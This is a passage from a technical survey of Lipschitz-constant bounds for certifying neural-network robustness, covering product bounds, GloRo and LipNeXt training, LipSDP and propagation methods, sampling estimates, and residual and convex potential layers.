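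The product bound, by contrast, grows with the network's width. The first matrix has spectral norm about $\sqrt2\,(1+\sqrt{d/N})$ and the output weights have length about $\sqrt N$, so their product is about $\sqrt2\,(\sqrt N+\sqrt d)$. For $d = 784$ inputs and $N = 1{,}024$ units, this is 85. With 100,000 units it is 487, although the gradient at a typical input still has length about $\sqrt{784} = 28$. Widening the network can therefore make the product bound arbitrarily loose.

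SeqLip accounts for how the matrices align, but it still becomes arbitrarily loose as the network widens because it lets the units' slopes vary freely. Some choice of slopes would turn on only the units whose contributions add up, giving a gradient of length at least about √(2N)/π for N units, or 142 for 100,000 units. An actual input has only 784 values to vary, so it cannot set 100,000 units that selectively.

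For deeper random networks, Geuchen and colleagues proved a lower bound of √d/4, provided the layers are wide enough. Their upper bound grows very slowly with width but exponentially with depth. The product bound also grows exponentially with depth, by a factor of about 2.8 per hidden layer. These results confirm that width makes the product bound loose, but leave open whether depth does too in random networks.

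### The formula or the weights

The same function can have very different product bounds. Dividing a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by 1,000 and multiplying its outgoing weights by 1,000 leaves the network's output unchanged. But larger factors can raise the product without limit, as Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*.

Rescaling can also lower the bound. On a small MNIST network with 100 units per layer, Kuang and colleagues searched for the rescaling that gave the smallest product of layer norms. The search took 31 seconds and lowered the bound from 26.78 to 21.94. A semidefinite program took almost five minutes to reach 17.88, so rescaling alone achieved more than half of that reduction.

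Even after the best rescaling, the product bound can be loose, partly because it does not depend on the added constants. Suppose a network with one input adds up 50 units that compute max(0, x − b) and subtracts 50 units that compute max(0, x − c). If b = c, the output is always 0 and so is the Lipschitz constant. If b = 0 and c = 1, the output rises with slope 50 between 0 and 1. The product bound is 100 in both cases. Any upper bound that does not use the added constants must be at least 50 for both networks.

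Uneven stretching also inflates the product. Suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the next divides it by 10, with no activation in between. Together they leave the input unchanged, but the product of their norms is 10. Kuang and colleagues proved that when a chain of linear layers leaves its input unchanged, the product bound is exact if and only if each matrix stretches all directions equally. Minimizing the product while preserving the function leads to such matrices.

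From this they conclude more generally that a network with many more weights than it needs can have a smaller product of layer norms with almost no change in the function it computes, so the bound becomes tight if training penalizes the product. The theorem covers only linear layers, and the conclusion rests on experiments for ReLU networks.

Ordinary networks can be hard to certify even with a tight bound, because the functions themselves can be very steep. On a CIFAR-10 image tested by Brau and colleagues, an ordinary ResNet-56, a deep image classifier, had a margin of 10.2 but lost all of it within a distance of about 0.07, an average drop of about 146 per unit of distance. Even the exact Lipschitz constant could not have certified a radius above about 0.07, because the predicted class changes there.

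The other network had a certified radius of about 0.24. With a Lipschitz constant of 1 for the whole list of scores, this requires a margin of only 0.24 × √2 ≈ 0.34, one-thirtieth of ResNet-56's margin. The comparison covers a single image, but it shows why networks like ResNet-56 would need different weights as well as a better formula.

### Training against the bound

*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) introduced GloRo, a training method that makes the product bound part of the objective. GloRo adds an output to the classifier that stands for "not certified". This output's score is the runner-up's score plus the largest reduction in the margin that the bound allows for a perturbation of the chosen size. A prediction is certified if the winning class scores higher than this extra output. Training with the usual loss then encourages larger margins and smaller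 matrix norms.

*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* reports that the product of layer norms in these networks was several orders of magnitude smaller than in ordinarily trained ones, and much closer to the true constant. The steepest local slopes found were 6–35% of the bound, compared with practically zero in ordinary networks. The bound was therefore at most about 3 to 17 times the true constant, and probably less, because the search may have missed the steepest slopes.

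Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, measure the remaining looseness more directly. They used GloRo to train an MNIST network with eight hidden layers of 128 ReLU units. At a radius of 0.3, the product bound certified 95.74% of the predictions on the test images, and 97.46% of the predictions stayed the same under several attacks. A tighter bound could therefore have certified at most 1.72 percentage points more. An ordinarily trained network of similar depth can have a product bound hundreds or thousands of times too large, so most of that looseness comes from the weights that ordinary training produces.

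GloRo also certified more than BCP, a method that uses tighter local bounds in both training and certification. Leino and colleagues proved that local bounds cannot raise the highest certified accuracy achievable on a dataset. Like the later theorem about decision boundaries and tight certificates, this result is about the best possible function, which training may not find.

Kuang and colleagues combined a penalty on the product of layer norms with a new activation function. Each hidden unit outputs both the cosine and the sine of its pre-activation. The squares of the two slopes always add up to 1, so the activation layer preserves the length of every small change and no unit can switch off. The output weights can do the work of the biases, whose effect the product bound then includes. During training, the penalty coefficient rises while the product is above its target and falls while it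 is below.

They trained MNIST classifiers with ten limits on the Lipschitz constant, from 10 to 100. At the seven loosest limits, their method had a lower training loss than five alternatives, four of which were based on more sophisticated bounds. At the three strictest limits, a residual design called CPL did better. ReLU networks with the same penalty had a higher training loss than networks with the new activation at every limit. Their loss was six times as high at a limit of 10, twelve times as high at 27.8 and less than twice as high at 100, so the activation mattered most at intermediate limits.

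The practical gain is less clear, because all methods reached between 98.05% and 98.79% test accuracy at every limit, and the results do not include the number of test images certified for each network.

### Layers that preserve length

Instead of penalizing the norms, one can build the network so that every layer has a Lipschitz constant of 1. The simplest choice for the weights is an orthogonal matrix, which preserves the length of every vector. Since it stretches all directions equally, every direction attains the maximum stretch, and the alignment condition holds automatically.

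ReLU does not always preserve the length of a small change, because it discards the coordinates of inactive units. Designers who want to preserve length therefore often use activations whose slope always has size 1, such as the absolute value, or functions that sort their inputs in pairs. Away from kinks, a stack of orthogonal matrices and these activations preserves the length of every sufficiently small change, so its Lipschitz constant is exactly 1, which equals the product bound.

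Brau and colleagues distinguish three ways to keep the matrices orthogonal during training. The first adds a penalty that pulls the weights toward orthogonality, but usually leaves them only approximately orthogonal. The second uses a formula that turns any matrix $\theta$ into an orthogonal one, such as the matrix exponential of $\theta-\theta^{\top}$, which the network must evaluate throughout training. The third modifies the optimizer so that each update leads from one orthogonal matrix to another.

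Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) used the third approach in *LipNeXt* to scale such networks to two billion parameters. Each update multiplies the weight matrix by the exponential of a small matrix, and they approximate this exponential with the first few terms of its series. Once per pass through the training data, they replace the weight matrix with the nearest orthogonal matrix to remove accumulated errors.

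LipNeXt combines information from neighboring parts of an image by shifting some of the channels by one position. Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution that acts on one channel, moves one pixel at a time and wraps around at the edges preserves all distances only if its kernel has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution can only shift the image and perhaps reverse its sign.

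Brau and colleagues note that even with a Lipschitz constant of 1, the certified radii are close to zero if the margins are close to zero. Training therefore has to produce larger margins, for example by subtracting a fixed amount from the correct class's score before computing the loss.

The table gives results for LipNeXt with 256 million parameters, or 512 million where Hu and colleagues added synthetic training images. CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet contain small photographs in 100 and 200 classes, respectively. Certified accuracy is the percentage of test images that the network classifies correctly with a certified Euclidean radius of at least the stated value.

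| Dataset | Accuracy | Certified at 0.14 | Certified at 0.28 | Certified at 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-10, generated images added | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 57.4 | 44.1 | 31.9 | 22.2 |
| CIFAR-100, generated images added | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 |

On ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 classes, the two-billion-parameter model reached 57.0% accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.14. Ordinary classifiers have exceeded 80% accuracy for years, so getting the guarantee means giving up more than 20 percentage points. The version trained for a larger radius of 1 did much worse, classifying 41.0% of the images correctly and certifying 22.4%.

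The trade-off also appears between designs. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, an older method called AOL reached 49.0% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.42, compared with LipNeXt's 43.3%, but its ordinary accuracy was only 71.6%. Enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raised its ordinary accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered its certified accuracy at that radius from 45.9% to 43.3%.

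Hu and colleagues attribute this decline to overfitting on a small dataset. Consistent with that, adding generated images to the training data raised the 256-million-parameter model's certified accuracy at 0.14 from 73.2% to 79.2%. More data can also help a much smaller model nearly match a larger one. With generated images, an earlier 86-million-parameter model, BRONet, reached 40.7% certified accuracy on ImageNet at 0.14, almost as high as the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt without them, although LipNeXt's ordinary accuracy was still nearly five points higher.

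Accuracy on ImageNet continued to improve with model size. On a subset of 400 classes, widening a 32-layer LipNeXt from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Adding depth helped less, and doubling the layers from 64 to 128 at a width of 2,048 brought no gain.

### When the computed norm is too small

All these certificates require the program to compute the norms exactly or overestimate them. The usual method, power iteration, starts with a random vector $v$, repeatedly replaces it with $M^{\top}Mv$, and measures how much $M$ stretches the result. The vector gradually turns toward the direction that $M$ stretches most. But $M$ stretches no vector by more than the spectral norm of $M$, so stopping early gives an underestimate.

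A matrix that doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged has norm 2. Power iteration estimates this norm as 1.58, then 1.96, then 1.997 when it starts from (1, 1), but it returns 1 at every step when it starts from (0, 1). In a network with ten matrices, underestimating each norm by 2% makes the product 18% too small and the certified radii 22% too large.

Gram iteration avoids this by approaching the norm from above. It repeatedly replaces the matrix $M$ with $M^{\top}M$. After $n$ rounds, it takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is never smaller than the spectral norm, and then takes the $2^n$-th root. For the same matrix it gives 2.24, 2.03 and 2.001.

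Tobler and colleagues found that the published GloRo code could issue false certificates, though for a different reason. Its power iteration had a bug that made the computed norms far too small for matrices with small weights. To exploit it, they trained an ordinary MNIST network, then repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer while doubling those of the last. This rescaling changes neither the ReLU network's function nor the true product of its layer norms.

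The code then reported that 98.42% of the test images were correctly classified and certified at a radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found an adversarial example within the certified radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images. Anyone who publishes a model could use this trick to make it look robust.

The code had two more flaws. It certified any input at any radius if all its class scores were equal, even though the slightest change to the input could decide its class. Rounding errors could also produce a Lipschitz constant of 0 for networks with extremely small weights.

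Tobler and colleagues then wrote their own certifier in Dafny, a programming language that checks mathematical proofs about the code. It uses Gram iteration and exact fractions instead of rounded numbers. The proofs assume a few standard facts about matrices. On the MNIST network with eight hidden layers, the GloRo code certified 95.76% of the predictions, only 0.02 percentage points more than the verified program. The verified program was therefore sound with almost no loss of tightness, but it was slower. Computing the norms took about 20 minutes for a network trained on Fashion-MNIST (small grayscale images of clothing) and hours for a CIFAR-10 network. After that, each prediction took about 8 milliseconds to certify.

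Networks built from orthogonal matrices need no norm estimates, but their bound relies on the matrices really being orthogonal. LipNeXt is trained with approximate updates and 16-bit numbers, and Brau and colleagues caution that its constant therefore depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline. It has 32 blocks with three such matrices each, so if every matrix had a norm of 1.001 instead of 1, the norm of their product could reach 1.10 and the certified radii could be 10% too large. The verified certifier cannot check this, because it accepts only fully connected ReLU networks without biases.

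## Bounds that are computed instead of written down

Proposition 2.2 fixes every slope in advance, one term at a time. For deeper networks, most researchers gave up on closed-form expressions and used programs to account for the unknown slopes. These programs differ in running time and tightness, and the result is not always a bound.

### One inequality for each hidden unit

LipSDP, the semidefinite program of Fazlyab and colleagues, starts by bounding how much a single unit's output can change between two network inputs that differ by δ. If the unit's slope always lies between 0 and 1 and its pre-activation changes by Δz, then its output changes by some amount s between 0 and Δz, which is equivalent to s(Δz − s) ≥ 0. For slopes between α and β, the condition becomes (s − αΔz)(βΔz − s) ≥ 0.

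With one hidden layer, the pre-activation of unit r changes by $u_r\cdot\delta$, and the score difference changes by $\sum_r v_r s_r$. We want a small number ρ such that the square of this change is at most $\rho\|\delta\|_2^2$. It is enough to find non-negative multipliers $\lambda_r$ for which

$$\rho\|\delta\|_2^2-\Big(\sum_r v_r s_r\Big)^2-2\sum_r\lambda_r\,s_r\,(u_r\cdot\delta-s_r)\;\ge\;0$$

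for all δ and s. The last sum is never negative for changes that the network can actually produce, so the first term must then be at least as large as the second, and √ρ bounds the Lipschitz constant. The left side is quadratic in δ and s. It is non-negative everywhere exactly when its matrix has no negative eigenvalue, which the symbol ⪰ 0 expresses:

$$\begin{pmatrix}\rho I & -W^{\top}T\\ -TW & 2T-vv^{\top}\end{pmatrix}\succeq 0$$

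Here W is the first weight matrix and T is the diagonal matrix of the multipliers. The entries are linear in ρ and the multipliers, so a solver can find the smallest ρ.

Proposition 2.2 can count a unit as on in one term and off in another. In LipSDP, each $s_r$ is a single unknown that has the same value wherever it appears. The three-unit network shows the difference. On a ball where the first two units are always on and the third can switch, the formula gives 2.45. The score changes by $\delta_1+\delta_2+s$, with s between 0 and $\delta_2-\delta_1$. With ρ = 4 and a multiplier of 2 for the third unit, the left side of the condition equals

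$$(\delta_1+\delta_2-s)^2+2(\delta_2-\delta_1-s)^2$$

which cannot be negative. The bound is therefore √4 = 2, the exact local constant.

The published version of LipSDP uses the same slope limits for all inputs, so it bounds the global constant. For the three-unit network, the multipliers 5, 5/2 and 5/3 give a bound of √5, which is also exact.

The method needs activations that act on each unit separately and have limited slopes, which excludes activations that sort their inputs. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (2024) derives replacement inequalities for three activations of this excluded kind.

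### How far off the semidefinite bound can be

Wang, Prakriya and Jha (2022), in *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness*, derive the same semidefinite program from the on-or-off choices. They write each slope as (1 + ε)/2, with ε equal to 1 or −1, so the squared gradient is quadratic in the ε's. They then replace each ε with a vector of length 1 and each product of two ε's with an inner product. This cannot lower the maximum, and it turns an intractable search into the semidefinite program.

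For one hidden layer, Wang and colleagues proved that this program and LipSDP are duals that give the same number, one as a maximum and the other as a minimum. The little Grothendieck inequality, a result from functional analysis, limits the overestimate to a factor of √(π/2), or about 1.25. For p = ∞, a similar program overestimates by a factor of at most 1.783. They cite hardness results for the underlying matrix problems which suggest that no efficient method can improve on either factor for all weights.

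The guarantee compares the bound with the largest gradient possible when all slopes vary freely. For convex networks without added constants, that is the true Lipschitz constant, so LipSDP is at most about 25% too high. For other networks, the true constant can be much smaller, so the error can be larger. For example, the true constant of max(0, x) − max(0, −x) is 1, but letting the slopes vary freely gives 2.

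In their 2019 experiments, Fazlyab and colleagues report that their LipSDP bounds on MNIST networks almost coincide with the true constant. Their evidence is a comparison with the norm of the product of all the weight matrices, which they describe as a lower bound on the constant. But that norm can exceed the constant, as it does for max(0, x) − max(0, −x), where the norm is 2 and the true constant is 1. The comparison does show that LipSDP was close to the best bound possible with free slopes, but not how close either was to the true constant.

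### More layers

In a deep network, the pre-activation changes in one layer are weighted sums of the output changes in the layer before. Adding up the inequalities for all units gives a matrix whose size grows with the total number of units. Even with one hidden layer, the solver's time rose from 5 seconds for 500 units to 12 minutes for 3,000. A faster variant with one multiplier per layer took 8 minutes for 3,000 units, but its bound is looser, at 2.35 instead of 2.24 on the three-unit network.

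Fazlyab and colleagues also computed a Lipschitz bound for a network with 500 hidden layers of 100 units each in 12 minutes. They split the network into five-layer pieces and multiplied the bounds for each piece, which ignores any cancellation between pieces.

Their most accurate variant is wrong because it adds inequalities for pairs of units, assuming that the slope condition also holds for the difference between two units. Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, gave a counterexample. One ReLU unit's input rises from −1.5 to 0, so its output stays at 0, while another's input and output both rise from 0 to 1. The first input minus the second rises by 0.5, but the first output minus the second falls by 1, which the slope condition does not allow. They also built a network with two hidden units that closely follows the cosine function,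 so its Lipschitz constant is about 1, and showed that the variant accepts arbitrarily small bounds for it. The variants with separate multipliers for each unit or layer are sound.

Later work has mainly focused on reducing the computation and memory required. The large matrix has non-zero blocks only on and next to its diagonal, and *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) uses this pattern to split the constraint into smaller ones. *ECLipsE* (2024) solves one small problem per layer in sequence, so its computation grows only linearly with depth. EP-LipSDP reformulates the problem in terms of eigenvalues. According to *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026), this keeps the optimal bound and needs much less memory.

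A solver is not strictly necessary, because any multipliers that satisfy the matrix condition give a valid bound. Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, point out that even the product bound corresponds to one such choice. ECLipsE-Fast, the quicker version of ECLipsE, makes a better choice using a recursion. It starts from $M_1=I$ and computes for each hidden layer

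$$\lambda_k=\frac{c}{\|W_kM_k^{-1}W_k^{\top}\|_2},\qquad M_{k+1}=2\lambda_k I-\lambda_k^2\,W_kM_k^{-1}W_k^{\top}$$

with c = 1. The bound is the square root of $\|W_kM_k^{-1}W_k^{\top}\|_2$ for the last weight matrix. Syed and Hu showed that any c between 0 and 2 is valid and that 1 is often not the best value. For the three-unit network, the bound is 2.47 with c = 1 and 2.35 with c = 1.35. On an MNIST network with 100 units per layer, raising c to 1.3 lowered the bound from 18.79 to 17.40. On random networks with 100 layers, c = 1.3 made the bound worse. There they did better by replacing the norm in $\lambda_k$ with sums of absolute values, which lowered one bound from 74.57 to 67.64 and took less time.

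### Training with the matrix condition

The matrix condition can also serve as a constraint or penalty during training. But it contains products of weights and multipliers, so it is no longer linear when both can change. Pauli and colleagues fixed the multipliers and alternated between reducing the prediction error and enforcing the bound. The bound holds throughout training, but they could not prove that the procedure converges.

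Yin and Lesage-Landry (2026), in *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks*, remove this uncertainty for one hidden layer by holding more of the problem fixed. They start from a trained ReLU network and keep its output weights, its multipliers and the list of training examples that activate each hidden unit. The predictions and the matrix condition are then linear in the first-layer weights, so a solver can find the best first-layer weights under these restrictions. The original network also meets the restrictions, so the new network cannot have a worse training objective, and the same holds each time the step is repeated.

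In regression experiments, the method reached lower objectives than existing methods, and on some datasets its networks were more accurate and more resistant to attack. The theorem covers only the training objective, so it does not guarantee an improvement on new data.

### Ranges for every derivative

A different family of methods keeps the slope ranges of the 2017 proof and carries them through the network. Suppose we have a range for each pre-activation over the ball, and therefore a range $[s^-,s^+]$ for each slope. Write $y_s$ for the derivative of the score difference with respect to the output of unit s. For a unit r in the layer before,

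$$y_r=\sum_s a_{sr}\,\sigma'(t_s)\,y_s$$

In the last hidden layer, $y_s$ is the output weight $v_s$. To go back one layer, we multiply the range of each $y_s$ by the range of its slope, then by the weight, and add up the results. The last step gives a range for every entry of the gradient. We take the largest absolute value in each range, and the q-norm of these values is a bound on the local constant.

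With one hidden layer there is only one step, and the upper limit for entry i of the gradient is

$$\sum_{r}\max\{v_ru_{ri},0\}\,s_r^+ +\min\{v_ru_{ri},0\}\,s_r^-$$

This follows the pattern of Proposition 2.2, with single units in place of pairs. It works for every p-norm and avoids the quadratic number of pairs, but a unit can now count as on for one pixel and off for another. For the earlier random one-hidden-layer network with 784 inputs and 1,024 units, on a ball so large that every unit can switch, a rough calculation puts the entry-by-entry bound at about six times the product of norms for Euclidean length, compared with 1.8 times for the pairwise formula. For p = ∞, it is a little less than half the product.

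Fast-Lip, a 2018 method for ReLU networks, bounds the derivatives layer by layer in this way. Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2018) found in *RecurJac* that Fast-Lip gives useful guarantees only for networks with fewer than four layers. RecurJac gives tighter bounds because it replaces a slope's range with a single value where it can. If $y_s$ is positive throughout the ball and $a_{sr}$ is also positive, their product with the slope is largest when the slope is $s_s^+$, so RecurJac can use that value alone. It multiplies these fixed slopes into the neighboring weight matrices and continues with a shallower network.

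The simple recursion gives a bound of 1 for the cancelling network from the discussion of a second hidden layer, because it adds the ranges of the two paths, 0 to 1 and −1 to 0. If we first multiply the settled slopes into the weights, the paths cancel and the bound is 0.

Zhang and colleagues report local bounds up to two orders of magnitude smaller than those from the best method without this recursion. The computation takes longer by at most a factor equal to the number of layers.

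Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, combine propagation with the semidefinite approach. At each layer, they use the bound computed so far to find a Lipschitz constant $L_s$ for the pre-activation of each unit s. On a ball of radius R around x, that pre-activation lies between

$$t_s(x)-R\,L_s\quad\text{and}\quad t_s(x)+R\,L_s$$

For the first layer, $L_s$ is the length of the unit's weight row, which gives the same ranges as in the 2017 proof. The method then finds the slope range of each unit, chooses the multipliers for that layer and moves to the next layer. When all slopes in a layer are settled, it merges the layer with the next, so it also gives 0 for the cancelling network. Rounding can make a solver return multipliers that narrowly violate the matrix condition, so the program checks the condition at each layer and uses a closed-form choice if the check fails.

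One test used a random network with 30 layers of 128 units. The product bound was 31 billion, while the gradient at the center of the ball had length 0.0015. As the ball shrank, the computed bound fell by many orders of magnitude and eventually came close to the gradient length. That is impressively close for a proven bound, but it happens only for small balls, where few units can switch and the network is almost linear.

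### Polynomial optimization and exact search

The gradient is a polynomial in the slopes, and its degree grows with depth. LiPopt, by Latorre, Rolland and Cevher (2020), bounds this polynomial with a series of linear programs. As the degree of the programs increases, the bound gets tighter and the programs get larger. *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization* (2020) describes LiPopt as a method for sparse networks with smooth activations, and mentions an extension to ReLU that adds polynomial constraints on the slopes.

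In practice, fully connected networks are too large for LiPopt. The degree must be at least the number of weight matrices, and Wang and colleagues estimated that degree 3 would take more than 200 hours for a network with eight hidden units. They also consider polynomial optimization too general a framework, because it includes problems that no efficient algorithm can approximate within any constant factor unless P = NP, whereas efficient algorithms can approximate bounds with free slopes for one hidden layer within a constant factor.

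LipMIP, the exact method of Jordan and Dimakis, describes both the network's output and its gradient computation with linear inequalities and variables restricted to 0 or 1. Suppose a quantity z lies between l and u, and a is 1 if a ReLU unit is on and 0 if it is off. The product y = az then satisfies

$$l\,a\le y\le u\,a,\qquad z-u(1-a)\le y\le z-l(1-a)$$

If a is 0, the first pair forces y to be 0, and if a is 1, the second pair forces y to equal z. The limits l and u come from propagating ranges. The same variable a appears in the conditions on the pre-activation and on the gradient, so the solver considers only slopes that some input in the region produces. LipSDP and the propagation methods cannot guarantee this.

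LipMIP computes the constant for p = 1 or p = ∞ on a bounded region with flat sides, such as a box. If stopped early, it still returns a valid upper bound. Letting a take any value between 0 and 1 turns the problem into a linear program, LipLP, which is faster to solve but gives a looser bound. Jordan and Dimakis consider exact search mainly useful for checking other methods on small networks, such as the ones-and-sevens classifier.

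### Estimating the constant from samples

Weng and colleagues compute a CLEVER estimate by drawing batches of random points from the ball, computing the gradient norm of the score difference at each point, and keeping only the largest value in each batch. They then fit a reverse Weibull distribution to these maxima, which extreme value theory predicts for maxima of quantities with a finite upper limit. The upper end of the fitted distribution is the estimate of the local constant. Each sample needs only one gradient computation, so the method works on ImageNet classifiers.

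The fit can be good even if the estimate is wrong. If the steepest part of the function fills a tiny fraction of the ball, probably no sample falls there, and the batch maxima do not reflect it. Such regions are easy to miss with hundreds of inputs. Zhang and colleagues therefore expect sampling to underestimate the constant in most cases, although comparison with the exact values from LipMIP showed both underestimates and overestimates.

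Goodfellow's staircase is an extreme case of this problem because it hides almost all gradients from the samples. *On Extensions of CLEVER* also proposed a remedy for functions that hide gradients, which is to compute the gradient as if the staircase returned its input unchanged, and tested it on a 121-layer ImageNet classifier. The remedy handles Goodfellow's example, but the evaluator has to know which part of the network hides the gradient.

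### The methods on the same networks

The three-unit network is small enough to compare all the main types of bound by hand. The second column applies to balls around (2, 1) with a radius between 0.71 and 2. The product bound and ECLipsE-Fast do not depend on the ball, so their values stay the same.

| Euclidean bound | All inputs | On the ball |
|---|---|---|
| Product of norms | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 2.47 | 2.47 |
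| Proposition 2.2 | 2.45 | 2.45 |
| Propagation, entry by entry | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| LipSDP, with slope ranges for the ball in the last column | 2.24 | 2.00 |
| Exact constant | 2.24 | 2.00 |

Propagation does well here partly because there are only two inputs. The calculation for 784 inputs shows that it can give a worse bound than the product of norms when distances are Euclidean.

Wang and colleagues compared global bounds for p = ∞ on one class score of trained MNIST classifiers, but did not include propagation. Their semidefinite program is the p = ∞ counterpart of LipSDP, and the sampled value is the largest gradient norm over 200,000 random inputs.

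| Network | Product | LiPopt | Semidefinite program | Largest sampled gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, 16 units | 579 | 259 | 185 | 175 |
| One hidden layer, 256 units | 2,697 | 1,012 | 425 | 307 |
| Eight weight matrices, 64 units per layer | 82 million | Not feasible | 8,327 | 1,131 |

For the smallest network, trying all on-or-off combinations also gave 175. This equals the largest sampled gradient, so it must be the true constant, and the semidefinite bound is 6% too high. For the deepest network, the semidefinite bound is almost 10,000 times smaller than the product bound. It is at most 7.4 times the true constant, and the ratio is probably lower because sampling can miss the steepest point. The computation took about five and a half minutes per class.

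Of the methods that bound a whole network at once, Syed and Hu's recursion ran on the largest examples, with 100 layers of up to 160 units, or about 2.5 million weights. Xu and Sivaranjani tested their method on networks with up to 70 layers and 120 units per layer, with a one-hour time limit. For one network with 60 layers of 120 units, their local bound was more than a billion times smaller than the bound from applying LipSDP to ten-layer pieces. They attribute such gaps to functions that are almost flat near the chosen input.

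All of these large networks had random weights. The largest LipNeXt classifier, which needs no such computation, is about 800 times larger than the largest of them.

The gain in certified radius is smaller. On an MNIST network with three hidden layers of 128 units, trained with a penalty on its gradients, Xu and Sivaranjani certified radii on average 6.14 times as large as those from the product bound.

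## Skip connections: what adding the input back does to a bound

A residual block computes x + F(x), where x is its input and F is a small network called the branch. The skip connection carries x past the branch unchanged. Residual networks, or ResNets, stack many such blocks. They are easier to train at great depth than plain networks because a block still passes on its input when its branch outputs zero.

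Skip connections do not put the existence of a Lipschitz constant in doubt. Write Lip(F) for the constant of the branch. A change δ in the input changes x by δ and F(x) by at most Lip(F)·‖δ‖. By the triangle inequality, the sum of two vectors is never longer than their lengths added together, so

$$\mathrm{Lip}(x+F(x))\;\le\;1+\mathrm{Lip}(F)$$

The bound for a residual network can be very loose. It multiplies one factor per block, equal to 1 plus the branch's Lipschitz constant, so 100 blocks with a branch constant of 0.1 give 1.1^100, or about 13,800. This is exact if every branch computes 0.1x, because each block then multiplies its input by 1.1. The bound is the same if every branch computes −0.1x, even though each block then multiplies its input by 0.9 and the network's true constant is 0.9^100, or about 0.00003.

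### The sign of the branch

Let v be a small change in a block's input and J the Jacobian of the branch. The squared length of the change in the output is

$$\|v+Jv\|_2^2=\|v\|_2^2+2\,v\cdot Jv+\|Jv\|_2^2$$

The middle term is positive if the branch's contribution, $Jv$, points partly along the change $v$, and negative if it points partly against it. The triangle inequality discards this sign by replacing the term with its largest possible value, $2\|v\|_2\|Jv\|_2$.

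The bound can be loose even when a branch does not oppose its input. If Jv is one-tenth as long as v and perpendicular to it, each block stretches the change v by a factor of √1.01, and 100 blocks stretch it by a factor of 1.64. Two random directions in a wide layer are nearly perpendicular, so a bound of 1.1¹⁰⁰ ≈ 13,800 could easily be thousands of times too large.

### Expanding the stack into paths

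The Jacobian of two blocks is $(I+J_2)(I+J_1)=I+J_1+J_2+J_2J_1$. Each of the four terms corresponds to a path that takes either the branch or the skip connection at each block. A stack of $n$ blocks has $2^n$ such paths. If we bound each path by the product of its branch constants and add the bounds, we get the product of the factors $1+\mathrm{Lip}(F)$ again. In the 100-block example, paths through about nine branches contribute most of the 13,800.

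Luo and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for any network whose modules form a graph without loops. They also give a second version, which they call "significantly tighter", that multiplies the bounds wherever all paths pass through a single point. For a stack of residual blocks, however, the two versions give the same bound, and the second only saves computation. With 100 blocks, it needs 100 factors instead of 2^100 terms.

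A formula in the style of Proposition 2.2, which bounds pairs of paths in the squared gradient, keeps track of signs until a unit can switch. For example, the block x − 2·max(0, x) has one input and one hidden unit. If the unit has slope s, the squared gradient is 1 − 4s + 4s². On a ball where the unit can switch, the formula sets s to 0 in the negative term and to 1 in the positive one, so the bound is √5 ≈ 2.24. The block computes −|x|, so its true Lipschitz constant is 1.

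Grouping the paths also takes more computation. In a plain network, every path enters through the first layer, so we could group the paths by first-layer unit. In a residual stack, a path can skip several blocks before it enters its first branch, so we need one group for every hidden unit in every block, plus one for the path that skips everything. Ten blocks of 1,024 hidden units give 10,241 groups and about 105 million pairs of groups, compared with about a million pairs in a plain network of the same width.

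### A block whose constant is at most 1

The sign can also be fixed by design. Meunier, Delattre and colleagues (2021), in *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks*, introduced the convex potential layer, or CPL:

$$z=x-\frac{2}{\|\theta\|_2^2}\,\theta^{\top}\sigma(\theta x+b)$$

Here θ is a weight matrix, and σ is an activation function with slopes between 0 and 1, such as ReLU. The branch uses θ twice, the second time transposed and with a minus sign. Its Lipschitz constant is at most $2\|\theta\|_2\|\theta\|_2/\|\theta\|_2^2=2$. The triangle inequality therefore gives a bound of $1+2=3$ for one block, and multiplying the bounds for ten blocks gives $3^{10}=59{,}049$.

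The true constant is at most 1 for any number of blocks. Let D be the diagonal matrix of the hidden units' slopes. The Jacobian of the block is

$$I-\frac{2}{\|\theta\|_2^2}\,\theta^{\top}D\,\theta$$

For any vector v, the number $v\cdot\theta^{\top}D\theta v$ is the sum of the squared entries of θv, each multiplied by a slope between 0 and 1. It lies between 0 and $\|\theta\|_2^2\|v\|_2^2$, so the eigenvalues of $\theta^{\top}D\theta$ lie between 0 and $\|\theta\|_2^2$. The Jacobian's eigenvalues therefore lie between 1 − 2 = −1 and 1. Because the Jacobian is symmetric, its spectral norm is the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, which is at most 1.

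The name comes from the branch being minus the gradient of a convex (bowl-shaped) function. Each block therefore takes one step of gradient descent on that function, which does not move two points apart unless the step is too long. The factor 2/‖θ‖² is the longest step that guarantees this. With a factor of 3 instead of 2, the one-unit block becomes x − 3·max(0, x), which has slope −2 for positive x.

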